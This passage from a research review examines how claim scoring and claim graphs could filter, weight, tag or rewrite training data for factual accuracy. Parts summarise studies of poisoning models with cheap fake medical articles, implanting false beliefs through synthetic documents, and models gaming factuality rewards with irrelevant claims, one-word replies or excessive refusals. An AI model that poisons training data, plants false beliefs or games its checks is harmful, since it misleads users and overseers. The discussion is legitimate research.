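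Mahbub and colleagues also scrambled some labels so that the set was less coherent but just as accurate, and performance fell by about eight points on both surveys. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect. Models evidently learn more from labels that follow a pattern. The same should be true of wrong labels, so coherent errors could do more harm than the same number of scattered ones.

The model may also find the wrong pattern. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact that were labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. They asked for accuracy, but nearly every method's predictions matched political leaning better. One method was a stand-in for ICM that takes less compute and repeatedly relabels examples in light of its earlier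 labels. They did not test ICM itself, and the model was small, with 8 billion parameters.

In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. The methods' confidence scores were about as high for the value judgements as for the maths. A curator who scored claims this way could end up with a "truth" column that mostly recorded political leaning, and might never notice without correct labels to compare it with.

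### The coherent fiction

In philosophy, coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another, without a foundation of beliefs that need no support. The classic objection is that a long novel can be free of contradictions and full of sentences that support one another. Adding chapters may make it more coherent, but doesn't make its events real. If coherence were enough, a reader would have as much reason to believe the novel as a history book.

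A related objection to ICM is that it is circular, because each label helps to justify all the others. Qiu and colleagues connect this to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's name for the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they agree. Some philosophers worry that mutual support between beliefs is circular, and prefer support that runs in one direction.

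Coherentists reply that the beliefs in question come from observations and reports rather than free invention. Agreement among independent reports is evidence even when each report is weak. Suppose two witnesses independently pick a culprit from 100 suspects. Each is right 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. The chance that both name the culprit is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the chance that both name the same innocent person is 0.7 × 0.7 / 99, or about 0.005. If they agree, they are right about 95% of the time.

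This is a strong reply, but it depends on two conditions that coherence cannot provide. The witnesses must do better than guessing, since two people who guess and agree are still right only 1% of the time. They must also be independent, and many web pages are not.

In a claim graph, a textbook chapter whose twenty claims all support one another is like a single witness with a detailed story. Three separate teams finding the same bacterium is closer to the coherentist's case. Neither Dung's method nor the solvers can distinguish these situations unless the curator also enters the source of each claim.

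Another option is to tie coherence to something outside the text. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) accept a claim only if a reader could deduce it from the claims before it, the question and accepted knowledge. When their system removes a wrong step from a maths solution, it also removes the later steps that depend on it. It can reach 90% correctness by this strict standard while keeping at least 80% of the original claims.

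A novel would fail this test because nothing in it follows from accepted facts. Most scientific claims would fail too, since evidence seldom proves them the way one line of algebra proves the next. The curator also has to choose the accepted knowledge, and Rubin-Toles and colleagues suggest Wikipedia or a maths textbook. If the curator chose a medical textbook from 1985, the claim about the bacterium would be rejected again.

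### What models do with coherent errors

Curators would have less reason to look for false claims if training already made models ignore them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in the other every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

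He then divided the probability that a model gave to the correct solution by the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. Models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the coherent rule. The second score was below 50% mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, it was 49.3%.

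The training therefore gave correct answers a modest advantage over random errors and none over coherent ones. In larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters), the shares were about 55% to 57% for random errors and 49% to 51% for coherent errors. Smaller models showed no preference for correct answers on the main set of problems, although the measure is biased downwards at those sizes.

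A more common test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, gave 87.4% for random errors at 86 million parameters. That figure is misleading because the test ignores the combined probability of the other errors. If a model gives half its probability to the truth and divides the other half among twelve possible errors, the truth is much more probable than each error but no more probable than all of them together. Krestnikov relied on this test in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew several claims after adding the better measure, including the claim that models prefer the truth because it is simpler to describe.

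The deciding factor seems to be whether the model can predict the errors. In one experiment, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, so the errors varied but followed a pattern. The correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%, although it still beat the wrong answer that the pattern selected. Krestnikov has no explanation for one result that does not fit, in which the correct solution, at 55.6%, beat a false rule that changed only the first multiplication and left the other steps correct.

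These are small models trained on artificial maths, and a model trained on the whole web has many other ways to detect a false rule. The rule may conflict with physics, accounting or a blog post that disputes it. But the acid theory conflicted with little else in 1985. It explained why ulcers hurt, why drugs that reduced acid healed them and why doctors prescribed those drugs, and its errors followed a pattern that any model could learn.

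A curator who deletes the claims that fit badly would therefore mostly remove scattered errors, which training already discounts a little, and leave coherent errors, which training does not discount. In Krestnikov's experiments, the model's preference for a coherent false rule depended heavily on how much of the data followed it. The model preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when the rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. Reducing the weight of a coherent falsehood should therefore help, but the curator needs some way other than coherence to identify it.

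## Using the scores on pretraining documents

Pretraining works on whole documents, but the scores described so far, whether based on evidence, repetition, authority or coherence, apply to single claims. A web page may contain fifty claims with fifty different scores. The curator therefore needs one rule for combining those scores into a page score and another for deciding what to do with the page.

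### One score per page

Suppose each claim has a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that it is true. The curator could score a page by the mean of its claim scores, the minimum, or the share of claims that count as refuted (those below 0.2, say). The table applies all three methods to invented pages on which every true claim scores 0.95 and every false claim scores 0.05.

| Page | Mean | Minimum | Share refuted |
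|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook chapter with 19 true claims and 1 false one | 0.91 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Debunking article with 4 true claims and 1 quoted falsehood | 0.77 | 0.05 | 20% |
| Hoax with 1 true claim and 4 false ones | 0.23 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 4 false claims among 50 correct football results | 0.88 | 0.05 | 7% |

The minimum is the same for all four pages, so a curator who deletes pages with a low minimum loses the textbook chapter and the debunking article along with the hoax. Losing debunking articles is especially harmful because no filter catches every hoax, and those that remain would have no rebuttal in the corpus. The mean and the share of refuted claims are less sensitive to a single false claim, but true claims can mask false ones on the same page, and the page of football results scores better than the debunking article on both measures.

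Scoring what the page asserts is better. If a page denies a claim that scores *s*, the curator can count 1 − *s* instead. The quoted falsehood then adds 0.95 to the debunking article's total, and the article scores well under all three rules. This depends on a stance detector classifying the page correctly. If the detector classified a hoax as a debunking article, every falsehood in the hoax would count in its favor.

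Denials also cause errors in programs that look claims up. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang et al., 2025) describes a screen that compares medical statements with a knowledge graph. The screen matched "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" to the nearest positive statement, that aspirin may treat it. The graph had no such link, so the screen would have labeled a true denial false. The researchers added a step that detects words such as "not" and reverses the verdict.

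The fix works for aspirin, but it treats every denial of a link as true if the graph lacks that link. A medical graph from 1985 would probably have had no link between bacteria and ulcers, so "bacteria do not cause ulcers" would have passed.

### Deleting and weighting

The simplest action is a hard threshold: keep a document *d* if its score is at least some number *τ*, and delete it otherwise. Weighting puts a factor *w* for each document into the training loss instead:

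loss = −Σ *w*(*d*) log *p*(*d*),

where the sum runs over all documents and *p*(*d*) is the probability that the model gives to the document's text. A hard threshold is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

Wrong scores do less damage with weighting than with deletion. If the 12 ulcer pages that blame stress or acid score 0.9 each and the three pages on the bacterium score 0.4 each, a threshold of 0.5 deletes all three and, as before, raises the best probability of "stress or acid" from 0.8 to 1. Weighting each page by its score gives the two groups total weights of 10.8 and 1.2, so that probability rises only to 0.9. A minimum weight of 0.5 would keep it to about 0.88.

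A curator can also weight parts of a page differently. The loss is a sum over words, so if the extractor stored the exact quotation behind each claim, the curator can set the weight of a refuted sentence to zero and leave the other weights unchanged. The model still reads that sentence as context for the next one, but isn't trained to produce it. With this method, the curator could keep the textbook chapter listed in the table as training data.

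Hard filters are practical at the scale of pretraining, at least when they filter by topic. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without text on dangerous biology. A list of blocked terms removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. For the last phase of training, the same kind of list removed 9.36% of documents, but only 4.96% when a classifier rechecked the flagged ones. A claim graph could work in the same two stages, with a fast keyword search to find pages on disputed subjects and the more compute-intensive scoring run only on those pages. Falsehood is much harder to detect by vocabulary than biology is, since a true page and a false page on ulcers use the same words.

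### Do large models need filters?

Mohri and colleagues have the best experimental case against filtering. They took a random sample of Common Crawl with about 670 million tokens, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each, repeating the same text many times. They measured the models' loss on three cleaner collections of text. The smallest model did better with most of the filters than with no filter. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions once training had gone on long enough.

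One test also deliberately added junk, in the form of extra web pages with their words in random order, up to eight times as much as the original text. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with this junk than without it, except at the highest amount, where its loss was still falling when training ended. A scrambled page still puts "France" near "Paris", and that association is useful to a model with enough capacity to store it.

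Larger collections need more training before the filters stop helping. Unfiltered text overtook filtered text after the 1-billion-parameter model had made about one pass through the smallest sample, about three through a 2-billion-token sample, and about ten through a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens. They expect unfiltered text to overtake RefinedWeb, a set of filters that keeps 13% of the text, at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They cite an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest pretraining runs, about 2,000 times less, and a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. So filters should keep saving compute for some years. But the projection extends far beyond the tested sizes, because the full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample they trained on.

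None of the five filters tests whether a page is true, so these results provide little direct evidence about a claim graph. They show that deleting text does harm even when the text looks worthless. Mohri and colleagues treat false text as a separate case. A large model can learn to distinguish scrambled pages from normal ones, but it cannot distinguish a false page from a good one that looks just like it.

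Their appendix gives a simple theory of when a filter helps. It treats a large, well-trained model's answer as a vote among the training examples that resemble the question. Let *P* be the share of those examples with the right answer, *t* the share of right examples that the filter keeps, and *f* the share of wrong ones that it keeps. The filter then raises the log probability of the right answer by

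−log(*P* + (1 − *P*)*f*/*t*),

which is positive only if *f* is smaller than *t*.

A filter could do the most harm on the same questions where it could do the most good. One that keeps 90% of right examples and 10% of wrong ones would raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.94 to 0.99 on the astronomy questions in Mohri and colleagues' check of Common Crawl, where about 94% of the pages that took a side supported that answer. On the ulcer corpus, it would raise the probability of the bacterium from 0.2 to 0.69. But a filter built on the scores of 1985 might well have made the opposite errors, keeping 10% of the right pages and 90% of the wrong ones, which would have lowered the probability to about 0.03.

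In the check of Common Crawl, medical genetics had the most refuting pages, with 0.23 per question against 2.80 supporting ones. Another 14 pages per question neither supported nor refuted the answer, so a claim graph would give no information about most of the relevant pages, at least on the question at hand. Mohri and colleagues concede that models trained on the full pool probably learn some rare errors.

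*PretrainRL* (2026) raises a different objection to filtering. It argues that models make up facts mainly because some facts appear far more often than others, and that polluted data is not the underlying cause. If a corpus mentions brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as brand B's blue ones, a model may learn that shoes are red. Removing false claims would not help, because the claims about both brands are true. A filter that mostly removed obscure claims, as fact-checkers tend to, would make the imbalance worse. Giving extra weight to rare, well-supported claims might reduce it, which is a reason to weight claims rather than delete them.

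### A small dose of false medicine

Alber and colleagues showed that a small amount of false text can affect a model. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a public training dataset, with false medical articles that GPT-3.5 had written in the style of research papers. They then trained models with 1.3 billion or 4 billion parameters from scratch on the altered dataset.

The smallest dose with a significant effect was 0.001% of the training tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this dose, one million of 100 billion tokens, increased harmful content by 4.8%. The tokens were in 2,000 articles about vaccines, which cost US$5 to generate. Carew, who summarised the study for other doctors, gives a p-value of 0.038 for that dose, so the result is not very secure. Carew also points out that the study used only one training dataset.

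This can be reconciled with the finding of Mohri and colleagues, whose models coped with a corpus that was nearly 90% junk. A model's answer about vaccines depends mostly on text about vaccines, and all 2,000 articles were about them. In the formula above, *P* is a share of only the examples that resemble the question. The fake articles that Alber and colleagues planted also looked like research. Mohri and colleagues worried about this kind of harmful text but found little of it in Common Crawl on exam subjects. A curator who accepts both results would leave most of the web alone and concentrate on narrow subjects that someone has a reason to distort.

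Repairing a model after it had been trained on false text did not work well. Alber and colleagues told a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, supplied it with research abstracts, and trained another on 16,407 medical questions with answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful output. Their models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a modern assistant might respond better, but the result favours keeping false text out of the training data.

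The researchers used the study's knowledge graph to check what the models wrote, not to choose training data. GPT-4 turned each passage into triples, and the screen looked for each triple in a graph with 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 links. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 of 85.7%.

Those numbers are less impressive than they look. The supplement also gives a precision of 80.3% and an accuracy of 78.1%. The four figures together imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen flagged about 57% of the harmless ones. A program that flagged every passage would have had an F1 of about 83%. If only 5% of passages were harmful, about 8% of the screen's flags would be correct, by the base-rate formula given earlier for fact-checkers. Used to filter training data, the screen would discard more than half of the harmless medical text.

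Much of the trouble comes from treating a missing link as a false claim. The researchers also tried the Unified Medical Language System, the graph behind the FAITH checker, and found that it contained only about 11% of a set of true relationships. It had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy. For comparison, they had GPT-4 judge the same triples without a graph and instructed it to answer "false" whenever a statement was still under research or debate. That may be a sensible precaution for a chatbot that advises patients, but in 1985 the same rule would have labeled the claim about the bacterium false.

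### Documents marked as false

If deletion does so much harm, a curator might prefer to keep doubtful pages and attach a warning, though the warning may have no effect on the model.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how to make models believe false things. For each of 24 false claims, they had language models write documents that treat the claim as fact, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and others were wrong but not absurd, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The trained models usually used the claims in related tasks and defended them in arguments, but they often gave up the absurd ones when challenged.

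The researchers then put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false statements. Both notices weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. The models could interpret the notices, since they easily identified the documents as untrustworthy when asked.

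One change that did work was replacing the documents with chats in which the model was instructed to pretend that the false claims were true. After this training, the model no longer held the false beliefs when the instructions were removed. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction helped less at the top of a document than in a chat.

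This result counts against labeling three pages "disputed" and doing nothing else. But the experiment was a harsh test of labels. Half of what the model read in this training argued for one falsehood, and nothing argued against it. Llama had also finished pretraining without seeing these notices on some pages and not on others, so it couldn't have learned what they implied about a page's claims.

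### Labels that carry information

Models can learn how reliable a labelled source is if the rest of the training data provides evidence of it. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested this with two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, that described the same chatbots differently. The training data also included descriptions with no outlet attached, which matched TechNews in 75%, 90% or 100% of cases. After training, the models answered in line with TechNews, the more reliable outlet. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, which Slocum and colleagues cite as evidence that models lean towards sources that appear trustworthy.

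The most likely reason for the different results seems to be that the label in the TechNews experiment predicted something the model had to get right elsewhere, whereas the warnings in Slocum and colleagues' documents did not. Nobody has tested the two kinds of label side by side. This explanation suggests labelling settled claims as well as disputed ones in a claim graph, so that the model can learn from the settled cases how far to trust each label. The model will then also learn the curator's record on settled questions and apply it to open ones, as happened with the accuracy scores for textbooks.

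*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, points out that ordinary pretraining gives models text without information about where it came from, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial style. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) is more hopeful. It hypothesises that a model groups authors by shared features, such as formality and agreement with certain facts, and learns that some groups tend to be truthful. The model can then recognise a false claim on a new subject by the group its author seems to belong to. But the paper defines truthful text as text that fits what most experts in a field agree on, so in 1985 text that blamed acid for stomach ulcers would have counted as truthful.

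Adding labels during pretraining takes little extra compute. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models with up to 8 billion parameters trained on each document's text together with information about its source, such as its web address. For the last 10% of training, the researchers left this information out so that the models would also work without it. The models learned more from the same amount of data and were easier to steer. The researchers were not trying to make the models more truthful, and *The SMeL Test* calls the existing work on such labels small proofs of concept.

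That last stretch without labels also limits what tagging can do. Suppose the curator tags the 12 ulcer pages on stress or acid "established" and the three on the bacterium "preliminary". A model could learn both views perfectly and give either one when the prompt includes the matching tag. Without a tag, it would have to average over both groups, and would again give stress or acid a probability of 0.8. Tags preserve the fact that there is a dispute, but some later stage of training has to teach the model which tag to act on, or to mention the disagreement.

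### Rewriting the page

A curator can also have a language model correct a page or cut its refuted claims, and train on the result. This keeps the true claims on a mixed page and removes the false ones, which neither a threshold nor a tag can do. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* describes a version for fine-tuning that removes incorrect claims from documents and merges the rest into new text. Elon Musk proposed a far more ambitious version in 2025, saying that his company's model Grok would rewrite the whole corpus of human knowledge.

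*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) contains a small but useful test of correction. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts reported that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and 24 of them were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 misleading passages among neutral text, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text alone. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

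The models trained on the misleading posts claimed that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. Correction removed most of the harm in this case. The numbers are small, though, and the three training runs on the misleading posts varied a lot, from 2 to 8 misleading answers out of 12.

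The rewriter needs to correct misleading wording as well as wrong numbers. Tian and Rizoiu also varied the number and the wording separately. When the training text used the misleading wording about arrests, models still reported arson arrests even if the text gave the police's figure of 24. A rewriter that only corrected numbers against a database would therefore leave the misleading story in place. It would also have to detect that "faced legal action" had become "arrested for arson", a small shift in meaning of the kind that claim extractors often miss.

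Their other experiment suggests that correcting text before training works better than correcting the model afterwards. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements for each of several countries, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers also used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards. Compared with models trained on true statements, the models trained on false ones led to the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often, but to the correct card 3.3 to 26.4 points less often. Later training on true statements restored the facts but did not repair the decisions that depended on them.

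Rewriting also has the worst failures of any action. A filter based on the medicine of 1985 would leave the ulcer corpus at 12–0, but a rewriter with the same beliefs could turn it into 15–0, with three research teams appearing to confirm the acid theory. The pages would no longer show what their authors had found, so nobody could discover the mistake by rebuilding the graph from the rewritten corpus. A curator who rewrites pages should at least keep the originals.

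A rewriter that applied one wrong belief to every page would also produce coherent errors, which training does not discount.

### A model trained on an argument graph

*Hi-ArG* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) is the closest published work to pretraining on a claim graph, but it uses the graph for a different purpose. Its graph has two levels. The lower level breaks each argument into its concepts and the relations between them, so "guns are killing people" and "guns can prevent killing" share the nodes for guns and killing. The upper level records which arguments support or attack each other.

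They built the lower level for the debates in args.me and used it to continue pretraining RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and GreaseArG, a version of RoBERTa that reads the graph alongside the text. In some training samples, they followed a document with related sentences found through shared concepts in the graph. The model then had to predict whether each sentence supported the document, attacked it or was irrelevant, using labels from args.me. They left the upper level out of pretraining because it closely resembled the tests they planned.

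The models were tested on two tasks, the first of which was matching long arguments to short key points. On this task, GreaseArG averaged 80.6 out of 100 without the extra pretraining, 81.4 after extra pretraining on plain text, and 82.6 after pretraining with the related sentences. RoBERTa scored 79.5, 80.4 and 80.3 in the same three conditions. The second task was to find claims in articles and identify which side they took. Pretraining on a mixture of plain and extended samples raised RoBERTa's macro F1 on this task from 59.0 to 61.1, but the same mixture lowered GreaseArG's key point score to 78.6. Key point scores varied by up to three points between runs, so most of these differences could be chance.

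Liang and colleagues did not score claims for truth, drop any documents or test whether the models' factual answers improved. But their method suggests an option that the others don't, placing a page's strongest opposing claim directly after the page. A model would then train on the acid theory and the bacterial explanation together, and the curator would not have to decide in advance which was right. Warnings that a document was false had little effect on models, so someone would need to test whether counter-arguments have more.

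## Using the scores on fine-tuning and preference data

Curators have more control over fine-tuning and preference data than over pretraining text, which is mostly pages that other people wrote. A model can write many answers to the same prompt, and the curator can use claim scores to choose among them. The curator keeps the best-scoring answer as an example to imitate in fine-tuning, and pairs a better-scoring answer with a worse one for preference training.

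### Building a preference pair

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues set out the basic method. They had a model write several answers to each prompt. They then split each answer into claims, scored the claims and averaged the scores for each answer. Whenever two answers to the same prompt had different averages, they marked the higher-scoring one as better.

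They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate scoring function. Let π(*a*) be the probability that the model gives to answer *a*, and π₀(*a*) the probability it gave before this training. For a pair in which *a* beat *b*, the loss is

−log σ(*β* log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) − *β* log(π(*b*)/π₀(*b*))),

where *β* controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls as *a* gains probability relative to *b*.

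Suppose a model writes two answers to "What causes stomach ulcers?" The first makes five claims:

- A bacterium causes most peptic ulcers.
- Aspirin causes some of them.
- Antibiotics can cure the infection.
- Robin Warren noticed the bacterium in 1979.
- Warren and Barry Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2004.

The correct year for the prize is 2005, so four of the five claims are supported, and the answer scores 0.8. The second answer is "Ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine, and they can be painful." Both of its claims are supported, so it scores 1 and becomes the preferred answer, although it doesn't include a cause. DPO compares whole answers, so training on this pair also penalizes the four true claims in the first one.

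The answer "I don't know" contains no claims to check, so its score is 0/0. Counting that as 1 lets a model get a perfect score by refusing every question, while counting it as 0 ranks an honest refusal below a wild guess that contains one true claim. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a sensible compromise for questions that come with documents. Its method ranks a refusal higher only when the documents don't contain the answer. When they do, it compares two answers on whether they attempt the question, then on support, correctness and completeness, in that order, and chooses the better answer at the first difference.

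Another option is to change the formula. If *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total, the curator could use *S*/(1 + *T*), or follow *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) and subtract a fixed cost for every claim from the number of correct ones. With a cost of one half, the two ulcer answers score as follows:

| Rule | Full answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| *S*/*T* | 0.80 | 1.00 |
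| *S*/(1 + *T*) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| *S* − *T*/2 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The last rule picks the better answer, but it also rewards padding, since every extra truism about the stomach adds half a point. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that training for the supported share tends to produce shorter, less detailed answers, while rewarding detail can produce accurate answers that have little to do with the question.

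A better rule would also measure what an answer leaves out. *OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) does this for image captions. It uses object-recognition programs to check which things in a caption are in the picture, and to search the picture for 2,792 kinds of object the caption might have mentioned. It combines the resulting precision and recall in one F1 score. Models trained on only the best-scoring 20% to 40% of the captions became more accurate without becoming less descriptive.

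Written answers have no equivalent list of things to mention, but a claim graph could supply one, made up of the well-supported claims about ulcers that a good answer should include. The curator would then decide what an answer must contain as well as what it must leave out.

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from preference pairs whose answers differ in style. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes choosing pairs with the largest gap in accuracy from answers whose lengths differ by less than 10%. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a judge model rates from 0 to 1 how closely the rejected answer agrees with the preferred one on the facts. If most pairs score high, the model is mainly learning writing style from the training set.

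### Scores from documents and scores from the model

Tian and colleagues scored claims in two ways, the first of which was to check each claim against Wikipedia. After training on pairs of answers ranked by these scores, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 made 2.00 false claims per biography instead of 5.19, and 17.06 true ones instead of 12.19. So ranking answers by the share of their claims that are supported does not always lead to shorter answers in practice, perhaps because the answers they compared were all short paragraphs of the same kind. For the older Llama 1, hired checkers rated 58% of the facts in its biographies correct before this training and 85% after.

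The second method scored claims without documents. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a model answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. The number of false claims per biography fell about as far, to 2.06, but the number of true claims also fell, to 11.31.

This score measures how settled the model is on a question, regardless of which answer the claim gave. A model trained on the ulcer corpus might give stress or acid as the cause in 16 of 20 answers. The acid claim and the bacterium claim would then both score 0.8, because both are converted to the question of what causes ulcers. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) distinguishes between such claims by rewarding those that recur across the model's own answers and penalising those that don't. But it would reward the acid claim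 and penalise the bacterium claim, because the model repeats what was common in its training text.

### FLAME

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training a model on more accurate text can make it less accurate. In a pilot, giving Llama 2 7B retrieved documents while it wrote biographies raised the share of correct facts from 39.1% to 55.4%. But after fine-tuning on these biographies, the model got only 35.7% of facts right when writing without documents, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on biographies it had written unaided.

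Preference training made the difference much larger. The share fell to 23.5%, with 34.9 false claims per biography, when the researchers marked the document-based biographies as better than the model's own. It rose to 41.6% when they ranked the model's own biographies against one another. They attribute the drop to unfamiliar facts in the document-based text, which taught the model to assert things it did not know.

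FLAME therefore fine-tunes on the model's own answers for prompts that call for facts and on human answers for the rest. For preference training, it adds pairs ranked by the share of claims that are supported to ordinary pairs ranked by helpfulness, and discards a factual pair if the two answers differ too much in helpfulness. With Llama 2 70B, false claims per biography fell from 35.0 under standard training to 28.5, while true claims rose slightly. A judge model preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's 51.2% of the time. It preferred the answers of a model trained with standard fine-tuning and only the factual pairs 40.8% of the time.

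FLAME builds factual pairs only for prompts that the model classifies as calling for facts. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the model classified a question about whether the focus on engagement causes most of the internet's problems as not calling for facts. FLAME's claim scores therefore have no influence on some of the contested questions for which a curator would most want them.

### Later tests

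*Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) reports that nearly all the preference methods it tested improved biographies after training on biographies but did poorly on other datasets.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five methods, including FLAME, and could not fully reproduce any of them. They reproduced FLAME's accuracy on biographies, but a judge preferred its answers to the standard model's only 37.7% of the time. They then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ran the same four tests on each. Apart from two results on long answers, no method was significantly better than the unmodified model.

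Several models learned to exploit their scoring rules. One rule counted any supported claim, relevant or not, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant claims. A method built around short quiz answers produced one-word replies to prompts that needed several paragraphs. Switching the judge or the source of evidence changed the scores more than any training method did.

This seriously challenges the earlier results but does not refute them. Amatya and colleagues used substitutes for some unreleased components, gave one method a tenth of its original training, and started from a model whose developers had already tuned it heavily. A curator should probably expect smaller gains than Tian and colleagues reported, and should count refusals and missing details alongside errors.

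Other researchers have found the same trade-off. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which a model learns to refuse so early in training that it stops trying out correct answers. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), strict rewards for supported claims made long answers safer but less detailed, and a reward that combined support, coverage and relevance gave the best balance on two small models.

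*Thomson* (2026) comes closest to using a claim graph in this kind of training. Its reward checks the claims in a research answer against evidence, then links claims that lack direct evidence to the claims in the answer they follow from, so it doesn't penalize a sound inference just because no source states it. But each graph covers only one answer, and the system uses it to reward a model during training, not to select the data.

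### Training on what the model believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tests Lin and colleagues' explanation more directly. The researchers fine-tuned three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to write biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. They took the training text either from Wikipedia or from the model itself, split it into claims, filtered the claims and merged the remaining ones back into paragraphs.

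One filter kept claims that MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, classified as supported by the relevant Wikipedia article. The other used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is supported from the model's internal activity as it processes the claim. The researchers treat the probe's prediction as what the model believes. They kept the number of claims in each training example equal across the main conditions because shorter answers tend to contain a smaller share of errors.

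The table gives the results for biographies by Mistral 7B.

| Training text | Supported claims in new answers | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own text, filtered by documents | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
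| Own text, filtered by probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Across the three models and three subjects, training on the model's own text filtered by the probe always produced the most accurate answers, even though that text was less accurate than the text kept by the document filter. Wikipedia supported between 63.5% and 85.6% of the claims the probe kept, compared with 100%, by definition, of those the document filter kept. The probe's lead over the document filter in answer accuracy ranged from 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points.

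The researchers attribute this to familiarity. They argue that a true claim the model doesn't know teaches it to make claims beyond its knowledge, which does more damage than a few false claims it already believed. The Wikipedia rows support this. Every claim in that text counted as true, yet filtering with the probe still raised accuracy by about 6 to 30 points in all but one case. In the exception, the probe rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies, so Llama 2 had nothing to learn from. The probe's advantage over the document filter was also generally largest for rare subjects.

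A rival explanation is that the probe favours vague claims. For George Washington, the probe accepted "He was taught the classics" but rejected "Washington was born at Popes Creek Landing", while the document filter did the opposite. A model trained on vaguer text will write vaguer answers, which are harder to get wrong. One of the resulting biographies contained little more than the claim that its subject "came to prominence". Two people rated 100 biographies for detail on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.95.

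Length explains much of the improvement over the untrained model, since keeping random claims produced about half of that improvement. It explains less of the difference between the filters, because the researchers controlled for length.

The checker's errors could also play a part. MiniCheck agreed with human labels on 83% of claims in a separate test, and the researchers used it to filter the training text, label the probe's examples and grade the final answers. It must have passed some false claims and rejected some true ones, so the real difference in accuracy between the two training sets is probably smaller than the 14.4 points between 100% and 85.6%. The probe is also less "internal" than its name suggests, because it was trained on MiniCheck's verdicts on other subjects.

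A test with short quiz answers helps to separate these explanations. Fine-tuning Mistral on correct answers from the quiz dataset TriviaQA lowered its accuracy from 68.3% to 44.2%. Each answer was a single claim, so unfamiliar facts explain the drop more easily than vagueness or length. But the probe did no better than the document filter on this test, scoring 71.0% to the filter's 72.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Familiarity therefore seems to explain why the model's own text beats reference text, while some of the probe's further advantage may come from vagueness.

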